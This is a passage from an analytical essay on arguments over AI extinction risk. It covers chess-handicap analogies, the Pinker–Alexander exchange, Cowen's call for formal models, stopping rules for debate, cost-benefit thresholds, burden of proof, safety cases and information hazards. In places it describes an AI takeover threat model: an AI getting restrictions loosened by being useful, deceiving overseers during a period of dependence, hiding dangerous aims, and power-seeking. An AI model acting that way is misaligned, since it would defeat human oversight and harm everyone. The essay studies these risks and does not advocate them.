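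The chess argument also supports only part of the case for extinction. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* divides Yudkowsky's case into three steps: people are on course to build superhuman AI, it will gain a lot of power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to make sure it uses that power well. The chess argument supports the second step. Someone could accept it and think a hostile superintelligence with room to act would win 95% of the time, but put the chance of ever facing one at 10%. Their estimate of the chance of defeat by such an AI would then be 9.5%.

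### Matches with a handicap

Chess also offers some evidence on how far skill makes up for a lack of resources. Stronger players have long evened out games by starting without a piece, and engines have done the same against grandmasters.

In January 2016 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the ten best players in the world, played four games against the chess engine Komodo, with a different handicap in each. Komodo started three of the games with slightly less material, and all three were draws. In the fourth Nakamura got several free moves at the start but lost, so Komodo won the match 2.5–1.5. In 2020 the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon, whose rating was well below Nakamura's, beat Komodo 5–1 when the engine started each game without one of its knights.

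| Komodo's handicap | Opponent | Komodo's score | Equivalent Elo lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small amounts of material, or several free moves | Nakamura | 2.5 out of 4 (63%) | about +90 |
| A knight | Smerdon | 1 out of 6 (17%) | about −280 |

Ten games are too few for precise figures, but the pattern is clear enough. On equal terms, neither man could have expected more than an occasional draw against Komodo. The small handicaps removed most of Komodo's advantage over one of the world's best players but still left it slightly ahead. Starting without a knight more than cancelled its advantage over a weaker player. Great skill can therefore offset a limited disadvantage in resources, but a disadvantage doesn't have to be overwhelming to outweigh it. A knight is less than a tenth of the material that a player starts with, on the usual count of 3 points out of 39.

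Those results support people who want to restrict what AI systems can do, as long as the restrictions keep up with the systems. Suppose an engine gains 70 rating points a year while the handicap and the grandmaster's strength stay the same. A grandmaster who scores 83% with an extra knight this year will score only 50% in four years. Engines can also get better at playing with a handicap. Komodo generally chose moves as if its opponent would find the best reply, which is a poor way to recover from a lost position against a human who makes mistakes. Versions of another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have since been trained specifically for these games and have beaten grandmasters in fast games while a knight down.

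Nobody knows how large a disadvantage in resources greater skill can overcome outside chess. People start with nearly all the power stations, factories and armed forces, which is a much bigger lead than a knight, but a superintelligence might also have a much bigger lead in skill than Komodo has. A chess engine can reduce its handicap only by winning material on the board, while an AI might get its opponents to give back what they had taken away, for instance by being so useful that they loosened its restrictions.

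### How far the world resembles a board

Kaveh also objects to the comparison because both chess players see the whole position, the rules never change, and pieces go where the player puts them. In the world, much is hidden, other people have their own plans, and machines break down. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* that predicting the future is very hard, and that it would be hard for an AI with a long and elaborate plan too.

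Pinball shows how hard prediction can be. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* compares two balls that approach a round disk on almost the same path. Because the disk is curved, the second ball hits a slightly different slope and bounces off at a slightly different angle, and the gap between the two paths widens until the next bounce. If each bounce makes the error ten times larger, a player who aims to within a thousandth of a millimeter will be off by 10 centimeters after five bounces. A player who aimed a thousand times more precisely would be off by the same amount only three bounces later. If much of the world works like this, even enormous gains in intelligence would let anyone predict only a little further ahead.

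Good pinball players watch the ball and use the flippers instead of planning eight bounces ahead. Chaos is a serious problem for a plan fixed in advance, but much less so if the planner can keep correcting it. To make those corrections, an AI would need time and repeated chances to act, and its opponents could use the same time to notice what it was doing.

Luck has a similar effect. Poker players can't see each other's cards, and a beginner may well win a hand against a champion, but in 2017 a program called Libratus beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands. A player with a 55% chance of winning each round has about a 99.9% chance of winning most of 1,000 independent rounds. So the more a conflict between people and AI depended on a single attempt, the harder it would be to predict the winner from skill. A long struggle with thousands of small contests would favor the more skillful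 side if the contests were fairly independent, but they may not be, since one decision to cut off the power could end them all.

### Pinker, Alexander and the need for experiments

The best-known recent argument about the value of intelligence began on September 20, 2026, when Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who cowrote *AI 2027*, challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026) because he considers such debates a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth. He apologized for any offense but maintained that most doom scenarios are preposterous, beginning with the paper clip machine.

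In a passage that Alexander quotes from the letter, Pinker complains that these scenarios treat intelligence as an amount of power that rises from animals through dull and smart humans to an all-knowing machine. He thinks any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others. If so, an AI's lead in mathematics or programming is weak evidence of skill at taking over the world. He adds that an intelligent system can't get around its need for "knowledge about the world attainable only by observation and experimentation", which would mean that an AI could have a huge lead in reasoning and still have to wait for data.

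Alexander replied with evidence against the claim about mechanisms. He argues that GPT-6 is better than GPT-2 at practically everything, and that developers didn't have to train it separately for each skill. He cites an analysis by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on a benchmark, and studies that find a similar general factor in animals. He accepts that today's systems are uneven, but expects them to surpass people even in their weak areas as they improve. To mock the idea that intelligence is too vague to compare, he mentions a 2017 joke paper which argues that no machine can be larger than a human because size has many dimensions.

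Developments over the past few years support Alexander. In 2022 he, Pinker and others argued by email about whether larger language models would overcome the failures of GPT-3. Aaronson (2022) recalls in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* that Pinker's side was more impressed by the model's blunders, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities. Later models stopped making these simple mistakes. Pinker has conceded part of this. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on his letter, he admits he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering, independent oversight and human control.

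However, a general factor in test scores means only that a model that does well on one test tends to do well on others. Unlike a chess rating, it doesn't predict who would win a contest, so it doesn't measure how much of an advantage a high-scoring model would have in a conflict with governments and companies, which have their own AI systems.

Pinker's point about experiments is harder to answer from the record of progress, because the most impressive results come from fields that need few experiments. AlphaGo Zero learned quickly because it was given the exact rules of Go and could play against itself millions of times. Alexander also mentions that an unreleased OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Even if that proof holds up, it required no laboratory experiments.

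How much the need for experiments would slow an AI depends on the kind of work. Suppose a research project takes ten years, half spent thinking and half waiting for results. An AI that thought infinitely fast but ran the same experiments would need five years. If it chose its experiments so well that it needed only a fifth as many, it would need one year. Hanania's *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence* is an email discussion with Pinker that grew out of Hanania's article on diminishing returns to intelligence. The example also shows diminishing returns, since thinking faster doesn't help once thinking takes no time. But Pinker's argument gives more reason to expect that an AI would be delayed than that it would be safe. People learn from experiments too, and he would need a reason to think that a superintelligence couldn't learn much more from each one than they do.

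The delay could still be valuable, because an AI without its own laboratories would need people to run its experiments, and they might notice what it was working toward. In the comments on *We will be around in 30 years*, a skeptical post on the forum LessWrong, one reader argues that any designer of a radically new technology would have to build and test many versions, most of which would fail at first. Another sees this as a possible crux of the dispute, because an AI that depended on people for a long time would have to cooperate with them while they could still switch it off. But the same reader adds that the AI might do better by deceiving them.

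Pinker (2026) returned to the subject in November with *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, which opens by quoting the last stage of *AI 2027* under the heading "Really? Really?", the words Alexander had wanted to confront him with on stage. Pinker notes that 2027 is about six weeks away, and that Alexander puts the chance of extinction by AI between one in five and one in three. Mocking the story is fair, because *AI 2027* offered it as a best guess. But the mockery affects Alexander's estimate only if the estimate depends on the story, and the chess argument is meant to work without one.

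### Can the argument prove anything at all?

Many skeptics are bothered that the prediction doesn't depend on any particular story, because they feel this leaves them no way to argue against it. If they find a flaw in a proposed scenario, they are told that a superintelligence would have thought of something better. If nobody can describe how an AI would win, they are told that this is what one should expect with a superior mind. *We will be around in 30 years* accepts that AGI will be extremely powerful and might kill large numbers of people, but doubts that a single system will kill everyone within 10 or 20 years before anybody can respond. It grants that an AI could come up with plans that people can't, but calls this "a cheap argument that can be used for almost anything".

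One commenter asked whether the author had spent five minutes thinking about how to take control of the world as an AGI. The author had, and concluded that the plans would probably fail and get the AGI disconnected. The author then asked whether the commenter had spent five minutes thinking about why an AGI might fail. The commenter had, and every reason involved an AGI stupider than the commenter. Neither could lose this exchange, because each relied on a rule that settles the question before anyone looks at evidence. The author treats a plan as unlikely until somebody describes it, and the commenter treats an obstacle as temporary until somebody proves that no mind could get around it.

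The charge is correct about the weakest version of the argument, which is that a superintelligence could do anything because nobody can say what it would do. The same reasoning would support the opposite conclusion, since a superintelligence that cared about people could protect them in ways we can't imagine. If it fought one that didn't care about people, each would have a plan nobody could describe. We can't predict the outcome from unknown methods alone, because we also need to know the goals and the balance of strength.

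It also can't make impossible things possible. No chess engine can win with only a king, however clever it is and however bad its opponent, because a lone king can't give checkmate. Players know this without examining any lines of play. Some real-world limits are nearly as firm, such as the amount of energy available at a given moment. A skeptic who can show that every way of killing everyone would break one of these limits has answered the chess argument on its own terms. RAND's finding about nuclear weapons is an attempt to do this for one method. But nobody has a complete list of the world's rules, so a skeptic can rule out far less in the real world than on a chessboard.

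The stronger version of the argument, which relies on a measured advantage, can be tested. Anyone who believes it should expect more capable systems to win more often in contests with hidden information and real opponents, and to keep winning under heavier handicaps. The forecast should come down if systems keep improving on tests but human teams with ordinary precautions still beat them, and go up if the handicap that stopped each generation fails against the next, as removing the program's knight has begun to in fast chess. These contests could never show that an AI would defeat all of humanity, but someone who insists that no result would change the forecast is no longer making the beginner's argument, since the beginner's only reason to expect a loss is the games the program has already won.

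## How strict the standard should be and who must meet it

Skeptics can also make their position impossible to test by asking for more detail after every answer. In a blog post in late 2026, Scott Alexander illustrated this with an imaginary dialogue. A man doubts that the CIA could kill him and asks a friend to name one way. The friend says that an agent could shoot him in the chest. The man replies that he'll wear a bulletproof vest, and declares himself invincible. Soon they are arguing about which guns CIA agents carry and how good store-bought vests are, although the man's mistake came long before that.

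### How the demands escalate

In arguments about AI risk, a skeptic often asks for a scenario, gets one and disputes one of its steps. The person who warned of the danger repairs that step, and the skeptic asks how the repair would work. Each answer adds details for the skeptic to question. After five rounds, the two are discussing a technical question that neither knows much about, and they can't tell who is winning because they never agreed on what would settle the argument.

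A skeptic can cause this in good faith, since each question may be reasonable. But the longer the exchange lasts, the more likely somebody is to find a mistake, whether or not the danger is real. If each answer has a 20% chance of containing an error that an expert could spot, ten answers have an 89% chance of containing at least one.

The man in the dialogue is right that a vest makes one way of killing him less likely to work, but wrong to conclude that he is safe from an organization with thousands of employees. However, the joke works because everybody already knows that the CIA has money, weapons and trained staff, and that it has killed people before, so nobody needs a scenario to believe that it could kill one more. A superintelligence doesn't exist yet, and its abilities are what skeptics dispute. A closer parallel would be a man who hears that somebody may one day found such an agency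 and sensibly asks where it would get its weapons.

Alexander does answer the question about AI in general terms, and he gives the main reason to doubt some of his answers. He also complains that the standard moves in another way. Skeptics dismiss a surprising AI ability as unrealistic until a system shows it, then assume that somebody will have found a solution by the time it matters, so they never have to worry.

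### Switching scenarios and outcomes

Skeptics complain in turn that when they find a flaw in one scenario, their opponents offer another, and that when they argue some people would survive, they are told that loss of control would be bad enough.

*Levels of Doom*, a forum essay, describes the second move as a motte and bailey, which means retreating from a bold claim to one that is easier to defend. Someone who really fears extinction may frame the argument as being about existential risk, which also includes permanent disempowerment, even though the claim about extinction is what alarmed the audience.

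The essay also gives a good reason for the retreat from extinction to disempowerment. Many arguments for extinction would become arguments for disempowerment if AI systems cared about people just enough to keep them alive. An objection that works only against extinction therefore doesn't address the concern of anyone who thinks disempowerment is about as bad. But many people don't think it is, and some already feel powerless and fine. The essay therefore recommends distinguishing the two outcomes, because otherwise people can't disagree properly.

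In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne state at the outset which outcomes they count as a failure to survive, so readers who would draw the line elsewhere can see where they differ. They count extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. They exclude political control by AI systems that may still leave people a good deal of personal freedom.

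Switching scenarios can be legitimate too. According to Alexander, the debate in the 2010s was about a single AI that its makers kept locked in a box, while today it is about systems that companies and armies use everywhere. Developers had released their systems to the public, so anyone describing the danger had to change the scenario. The change would have been an evasion if critics had shown that a boxed AI was harmless and those warning of the danger had switched scenarios without lowering their estimates of the risk.

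### A stopping rule for both sides

Much of this trouble comes from changing the question in the middle of the argument. Two people who want to avoid it could agree on five things before they start:

1. They fix the outcome and the period. "Human extinction by 2050" is one claim and "loss of control by 2050" is another. Moving from one to the other is allowed, but it starts a new argument, and the old one counts as conceded.
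2. The person who warns of the danger chooses the scenario he considers strongest. The skeptic then names the steps that she thinks can't happen, and neither adds to the list later.
3. Specialists in the relevant field judge those steps, since neither of the two should be the judge.
4. The person who warns may repair each failed step once. If the repair fails as well, the scenario is refuted.
5. Each states in advance how far the result would change their estimate.

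The last item is the most demanding. Suppose the skeptic puts the risk at 2% and thinks that a disputed step has a 30% chance of surviving the specialists' review. If she would raise her estimate to 5% when the step survives, she must lower it to about 0.7% when it fails, so that the average weighted by probability is still 2%. If neither result would change her estimate, the step was never her reason for doubt, and she should name the real one. Likewise, if the person who warns wouldn't lower his estimate at all after losing his strongest scenario, he should say that the scenario was only an illustration and argue for the general claim instead.

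The argument ends when the specialists have judged the listed steps, even though both people will still have questions. Otherwise, the skeptic could keep asking for detail and the other person could keep supplying new scenarios forever. Ending the argument there doesn't settle whether AI is dangerous.

### Cowen and the safe uncertainty fallacy

The economist Tyler Cowen has pressed for a stricter standard than any scenario could meet. He first argued that no scenario deserves much belief in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), which points out that when the printing press and fossil fuels were new, nobody had much idea what they would bring. He recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI and considers every specific scenario, including extinction, fairly unlikely. He also thinks people talk themselves into pessimism because it is easier to describe how everything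 gets destroyed than how a changed world would work. He concludes that "we should take the plunge".

Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to reason that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander looked for a better argument in Cowen's post and considered three possibilities.

The first argument for a strict standard is that few things ever threaten to kill everybody, so without strong evidence people should stay close to this low base rate. Alexander questions this by asking what base rate would apply to a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. For AI, one person could count a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, none of which killed humanity, and arrive at about 0%. Another could count the dozen or so times that a more intelligent human species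 appeared and, according to Alexander, wiped out its predecessor, and arrive at about 100%. Choosing between these comparisons takes as much argument as the original question.

The second is that extinction is only one of perhaps a hundred possibilities, so its chance is around 1%. This reasoning lets anyone lower the figure by inventing more possibilities. The aliens might want to trade, study us, convert us or settle on Venus, but listing these doesn't make an attack any less likely.

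The third is that a danger nobody has proved should count as zero. Alexander compares this with early statements that there was no evidence the new coronavirus could spread between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, so there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

These replies rebut the reasons they address, but Alexander's own alternative has a similar flaw. He says that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50% probability. Someone totally uncertain about what the aliens on the starship will do would then give 50% each to their killing everyone, ignoring us and trading with us, which adds up to 150%. Like Cowen's supposed 1%, the 50% depends on how people divide up the possibilities.

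Alexander also doesn't address the best part of Cowen's argument. Cowen thinks that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending anyway, so there is no "ongoing stasis" to choose instead of AI. He adds that AI might help with other existential risks. On this reading, he is claiming that going without AI is also dangerous, not that AI will be fine. That is a reason to compare the two dangers, but doing so requires at least rough estimates of both, which radical agnosticism doesn't provide.

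### The models offered in answer

Two months later Cowen discussed AI on Russ Roberts's podcast, EconTalk. According to the episode description, which Cowen (2023) reposted in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he thinks people who fear extinction must make a more convincing case and are too willing to give up freedom to reduce an uncertain risk. *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* reproduces an excerpt in which he says he had asked many well-informed people for an "actual mathematical model" of how the world is supposed to end. Climate change and COVID have many such models, which researchers can test against data, but he said twenty years of serious discussion had not produced one for AI.

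Andreessen had asked for a testable hypothesis, but Cowen wanted a formal model, with assumptions people could inspect and results they could compare with data. This demand fits awkwardly with his March post, because if nobody can foresee the effects of AI, nobody can build a reliable model of them either. He could answer that this is his point, and that people who can't produce a model should be as agnostic as he is.

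Cowen was wrong to say that no model existed. Barrett and Baum had published one in 2016, *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*. It uses fault trees, diagrams engineers use to trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) describes another model, then under way. That model maps the main hypotheses and disagreements about catastrophic AI risk, from how quickly systems will improve to how people might lose control of them, and shows which depend on which. Its software lets users attach probabilities.

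In 2023 the MTAIR researchers built an interactive model around Carlsmith's estimate, which they describe in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. Users set a probability for each of his six premises and decide how much weight to give his argument compared with broader considerations, such as how humanity might fare alongside a second intelligent species. One set of inputs gives 0.37%. The figures supplied by reviewers of Carlsmith's report give a median of 9.15%, but they vary so much that the researchers also modeled the spread. When they fitted a curve to it, about one expert in ten came out above 17% and one in twenty above 27%. They note that two experts on AI risk may well give 15% and 80% for the same question, which would be very unusual for two meteorologists.

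This is a mathematical model with visible assumptions, so it meets half of Cowen's demand. It fails the rest because its inputs are opinions and nobody can check its output against a record of AI catastrophes. An epidemic model also relies on guesses, especially about how the public will behave, but researchers can soon check those guesses against new case counts.

The model could still give people a shared way to disagree. The MTAIR researchers cite a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, which had divided oil companies, fishermen, environmentalists and government agencies for decades. Once the parties had a common model, they argued about particular assumptions and goals, and 20 of 22 organizations agreed on one plan. This account comes from people who promote such models, and the case was easier than AI because people had taken apart oil platforms before. A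 few of Carlsmith's reviewers were also reluctant to divide the question into his six premises, so the parties to the AI dispute don't yet share even the structure of a model.

Somebody also opened an online prediction market on whether Cowen would publicly acknowledge by October 15, 2023, that such a model existed. The market had a deadline, as a good stopping rule should, but the outcome depended on Cowen, who had made the demand. One reader sent him a simple model in which AI systems become better aligned at first, then rapidly less aligned once they can deceive people better than people can supervise them. By the reader's account, the two agreed that it was cool but not actual evidence. Another reader thought that any mathematical modeling at this stage would be a "pretense of knowledge".

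Cowen's complaint still has some merit. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, finds that researchers on catastrophic AI risk mostly express uncertainty with narratives or multiple scenarios rather than explicit probabilities. That makes their work hard to use for setting risk limits or choosing between policies.

### Why an informative model may be unsolvable

A model based on opinions will not satisfy people who want a demonstration. Kovarik and colleagues asked what a more rigorous model would have to contain. To keep the question manageable, they chose the narrow hypothesis that virtually any goal leads to human extinction if an AI pursues it to the extreme. They take no position on whether this is true. They call it extinction-level Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people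 make it a target.

The usual argument for the hypothesis has four steps. First, people can't specify their values perfectly. Second, an AI with an imperfect goal has reasons to disrupt its surroundings, since it can use almost anything as a resource. Third, enough disruption kills people, because they depend on those surroundings. Fourth, restrictions eventually fail against a powerful enough AI.

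In Alice and Bob's dispute about the rocket, a useful model had to include the Moon's motion, but a model that did could still leave out something important, such as the Moon's width. Likewise, a good model must meet the researchers' conditions, but meeting them doesn't guarantee that a model is good. Four of the conditions come from the steps of the argument about AI, and the first in the table applies to any such model.

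| What the model needs | An example that lacks it |
|---|---|
| A serious attempt to describe the real situation | Chess, as a model of a medieval war |
| Human values that can't be reduced to something simple | A simulated world whose people care only about one number |
| Surroundings that the AI can change or take apart | An online conference space full of fixed objects |
| An outcome that represents human extinction | A boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
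| Some way for restrictions on the AI to fail | A copy of the Earth built in the game *Minecraft* |

For the last condition, the researchers accept any of several features, such as people and organizations that react to what the AI does, or effects that its designers didn't know about. Clever human opponents in the strategy game *Diplomacy* are flexible enough to count, but the simulated people in *The Sims* are too rigid.

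The real world meets all five conditions, and so would a perfect simulation of it. But a rigorous proof also requires that experts be able to work out a nearly best strategy for each goal the AI might have, and show that it is nearly the best. They can do that for simple problems and some forms of poker, but not for the real world or for any of the made-up worlds that the researchers use to compare their conditions.

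The conditions conflict with this requirement because each one makes the model more complicated. A world with 300 objects, each of which the AI can either leave alone or take apart, has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Adding people who fight back would make the model more complicated still. A large problem can still be solvable, since a simple rule may cover countless cases at once, as the rule about a lone king does in chess. Kovarik and colleagues therefore conclude only that a rigorous assessment might be exceedingly difficult, and they suggest splitting the problem into independent parts small enough to analyze.

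Work on power-seeking shows that a proof can succeed and still leave the main question open. Many arguments for AI risk rely on instrumental convergence, the idea that power is useful for almost any goal, so many kinds of AI would seek it. Thorstad (2026) observes in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that theorists tried to prove this because informal arguments had failed to persuade skeptics. The best-known theorem, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, shows that in a certain mathematical model, most goals favor keeping options open.

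Thorstad thinks the argument for extinction needs the much stronger claim that AI systems would seek power to a degree that permanently disempowers humanity. He writes that money helps him with many of his goals, but it doesn't follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He asks that a strong claim have "a correspondingly strong argument". This is a fair standard, and many informal versions of the argument don't distinguish useful power from catastrophic power.

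Thorstad's own evidence should meet the standard too. To show that language models understand morality, he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused for the right reasons. This shows that the model can recognize an obviously terrible plan when asked about it, but it is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do. Thorstad himself remarks that a system with dangerous aims would be unlikely to announce them.

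### How probable is probable enough

Governments and companies have to decide what to do even if nobody can prove whether the risk is real. How strong the evidence must be depends on what they would lose by acting and by failing to act.

Let *p* be the probability of a catastrophe if nobody acts, *L* the loss it would cause, *C* the cost of a precaution and *e* the share of the risk that the precaution removes. Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, people pay *C* for certain and still face an expected loss of (1 − *e*)*pL*. The precaution is worth taking if

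*C* + (1 − *e*)*pL* < *pL*, or *p* > *C* / (*eL*).

So people should act when the probability exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss they would avoid.

Suppose a one-year delay in building more capable AI would cause a million deaths, because new medical treatments would arrive later, but would also cut the risk that all 8.2 billion people die by a tenth. A tenth of 8.2 billion is 820 million, so the threshold for supporting the delay would be a risk of 1 million / 820 million, or about 0.12%. Someone who puts the risk at 0.2% and someone who puts it at 5% should then both support the delay, although their estimates differ by a factor of 25. If the delay would cause 50 million deaths, the threshold would be about 6%, and neither should support it.

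The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the amount of evidence needed depends on the precaution, and that a cheap one needs much less than an expensive one. Anyone who insists that extinction must be more likely than not before governments act is applying a 50% threshold, which would be right only if the precaution cost half the value of everything it could save.

A well-known weakness of the formula is that a large enough imagined loss can seem to justify acting on any threat. Suppose that extinction would also prevent a quadrillion (10¹⁵) people from being born, and that we count each of them as a loss. The threshold for the one-year delay then falls to one in 100 million, and few people could honestly say they are sure the risk is lower than that. By the same reasoning, if a stranger claimed that humanity would die out unless governments banned pencils, the ban would seem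 justified. Philosophers call this kind of argument Pascal's mugging.

It fails because the formula, as stated above, assumes that acting can only reduce the risk. Another stranger could claim that a ban on pencils would itself cause extinction. The decision should depend on the probability that acting prevents a catastrophe minus the probability that acting causes one, and nobody has any reason to think this difference is positive for a pencil ban. Multiplying the loss by a thousand makes both strangers' claims a thousand times more important, so it gives no new reason to ban pencils.

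Cowen's point about other existential risks means that the second probability isn't zero for AI either. Anyone who uses the formula must therefore give a reason to think that the danger is more likely without the precaution than with it. That requires a plausible causal account, meaning one with no clearly blocked step. The demand for a plausible account therefore still applies, but only as a condition for using the formula, and it doesn't require a complete scenario or a proof.

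We also don't need the quadrillion to justify acting on a threat that passes this test with a probability of 0.2% or 5%. In the example, the people alive today were enough to justify the delay. We should put much less trust in an argument for some measure when it works only by multiplying a tiny probability by an astronomical imagined loss.

### Who loses if the evidence is inconclusive

The threshold doesn't help people who can't agree on even a rough probability. They need a burden of proof, a rule for which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

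Cappelen and colleagues want to put the burden on skeptics. They ask how humanity would survive and find four main possibilities: scientists fail to build extremely powerful AI, people ban it, its goals keep it from destroying us, or people reliably detect and disable the systems that would. They argue that stories of survival can be as speculative as stories of destruction. This is a good reply to skeptics who accept "people will just switch it off" without asking how.

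They also argue that an optimist would have to be unreasonably confident to rule out any significant risk. That depends on what counts as significant. If each of the four safeguards has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the risk is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each has a 68% chance, which doesn't take unreasonable confidence to believe, the risk is about 1%. But as with the checkpoints, the same causes may defeat several safeguards at once, in which case the later ones should be given less than a 68% chance.

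Other writers put the burden of proof on the companies that build the systems. Yampolskiy says developers have to establish that the technology is safe, both when they release it and for as long as it operates, and safety researchers don't have to show that it may be dangerous. *Affirmative safety* (2024) says this is normal in high-risk industries with mature rules, where the manufacturer must show that the risk stays below an acceptable level. *Taking control* (2023) gives the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which limits the increase in cancer rates near a reactor to 0.1%. The paper objects to AI companies building ever larger systems until tests find a dangerous ability, because that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants them to stop.

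Both rules may demand proof that no one can give. If those who warn of extinction must prove it conclusively, they will always lose, because only the extinction itself could prove it. Developers may be just as unable to prove safety. *Taking control* admits that AI experts don't know how to show that a system is safe in this sense, so for now its rule would amount to a ban on the systems it covers. People who favor a ban may welcome that, but they should defend it as a ban and address its disadvantages.

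Physicists at Los Alamos faced a similar question about the first atomic bomb. In 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that the heat of the explosion could start a fusion reaction in the air that would spread around the world. Nobody demanded that he first describe in detail how it would spread. His colleagues, who wanted to build the bomb, took it as their job to show that it couldn't happen, and Hans Bethe soon found that it was extremely unlikely. A 1946 report by Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, written a year after the first test, explains that at any temperature the heated air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it, so the reaction would die out.

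That calculation covered every route at once, because the balance of energy constrained any sequence of events. The physicists could do it because they knew the laws that governed the reaction. A similar calculation would also end the argument about AI, but nobody knows comparable laws for the behavior of a superintelligence.

Los Alamos is a less flattering example in other respects, because the people who checked the calculation wanted to proceed and worked in secret. Arthur Compton, a physicist who led part of the project, would have stopped if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, according to an interview that the writer Pearl Buck published in 1959. With 2.3 billion people alive at the time, that is an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, fewer than the war killed on an average day. The limit looks far less cautious if future generations count too.

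A limit that low also requires great confidence in the calculation. If one calculation in 10,000 contains a serious mistake, and the risk is 5% whenever it does, the total risk is at least five in a million, even if the calculated risk is zero. The 1946 report concedes that its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. In 1954 American weapon designers expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, because they had wrongly treated part of its fuel as inert.

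AI developers who accept the burden can attempt something similar with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. *Safety Cases* (2024) reports that six UK industries use them, and sorts the possible arguments for AI into four groups: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, its developers can control it, it is trustworthy even though it could do harm, and people can defer to the judgment of other AI systems that vouch for it.

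The argument from inability is the closest to the Los Alamos calculation because it holds whatever the system's goals are. It is also the first argument developers can no longer make as their systems improve. They then have to argue from control or trustworthiness, where mistakes are harder to find and the system's goals may lead it to hide them.

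## Why a detailed plan can be dangerous to publish

Developers can usually publish the argument that a system is safe without putting anyone at risk. Publishing proof that a danger is real is riskier, because a complete demonstration that a method of causing harm works is also a guide to using it. When the woman in the burglary example told her neighbor that his alarm didn't cover the kitchen window, only he heard it, and he could buy a sensor the same day. If she had posted the warning on a notice board, burglars could have read it before he fixed the problem.

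People who warn about AI could refute a skeptic like Xing by explaining how to get past the obstacles between a design and a working weapon. But the same obstacles hold back attackers, who would value that explanation more than anything else in the scenario.

### What kinds of information do harm

In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) sorts the dangers of true information partly by what is passed on. Four of his categories matter most here. The examples in the table are invented.

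| Kind of hazard | What creates the risk | An example from burglary |
|---|---|---|
| Data hazard | Specific details | The code for a particular alarm |
| Idea hazard | A general idea, even without details | The thought that alarms often leave windows uncovered |
| Attention hazard | Emphasis on something already public | A newspaper's list of the easiest ways into a house |
| Template hazard | An example that others may imitate | A popular film about a glamorous burglar |

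An operational plan is mainly a data hazard. A scenario without technical details can still be an idea hazard, because a well-prepared reader may be able to work out the rest. Bostrom notes that merely demonstrating that something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make someone else more likely to succeed in building it.

The attention hazard is the easiest to overlook. There are countless ways to do harm, so an attacker has to search for one that works, and experts who publicly discuss the greatest vulnerabilities shorten the search. Bostrom therefore rejects the common assumption that discussing an already public idea does no further harm. Clumsy secrecy can also draw attention. *Spycatcher*, a book Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

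Years of warnings about how powerful AI could become may similarly have attracted people who wanted to build it. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI and had got many people interested in it, though Altman may have been teasing a critic.

Bostrom catalogued these hazards without estimating how common or serious they are, or weighing them against the benefits of openness. Calling a scenario an information hazard is therefore a reason to consider withholding it, but anyone who wants it withheld still has to show that publishing it would do more harm than good.

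*Protecting Sensitive Information* (Boyd, 2011) describes how the attacks of September 11, 2001, which took the United States by surprise, led an institute funded by the US Army to ask Hollywood screenwriters and directors to invent possible terrorist attacks. Officials kept the results secret, and one explained that their worst nightmare was to suggest scenarios to terrorists.

Officials can also misjudge what is safe to publish. In August 1945 the US government published the Smyth Report, a history of the atomic bomb project, after deciding that it revealed nothing vital. The physicist Leó Szilárd disagreed. Boyd cites the historian Michael Gordin, who considers the report perhaps the most important single source of American information for the Soviet bomb project. Soviet research institutes received 30,000 translated copies. The Soviet Union also had spies in the American project, so it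 would probably have built a bomb without the report, but the report gave its scientists a guide they would otherwise have had to write themselves.

### Who would learn what

Whether publication does more harm than good depends largely on who might use the information. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett et al., 2018) objects to the usual picture of a trade-off between open science and safe secrecy, because both can backfire. It reports that American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own program, a large-scale example of an attention hazard.

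If the likely attackers are a few sophisticated organizations, publishing something easy to discover does little harm, because they either know it already or soon will. Publishing the same fact is riskier if the likely attackers are numerous and unskilled, since many of them would never have found it on their own. A capable AI assistant could make these unskilled attackers more dangerous by helping them understand what they read.

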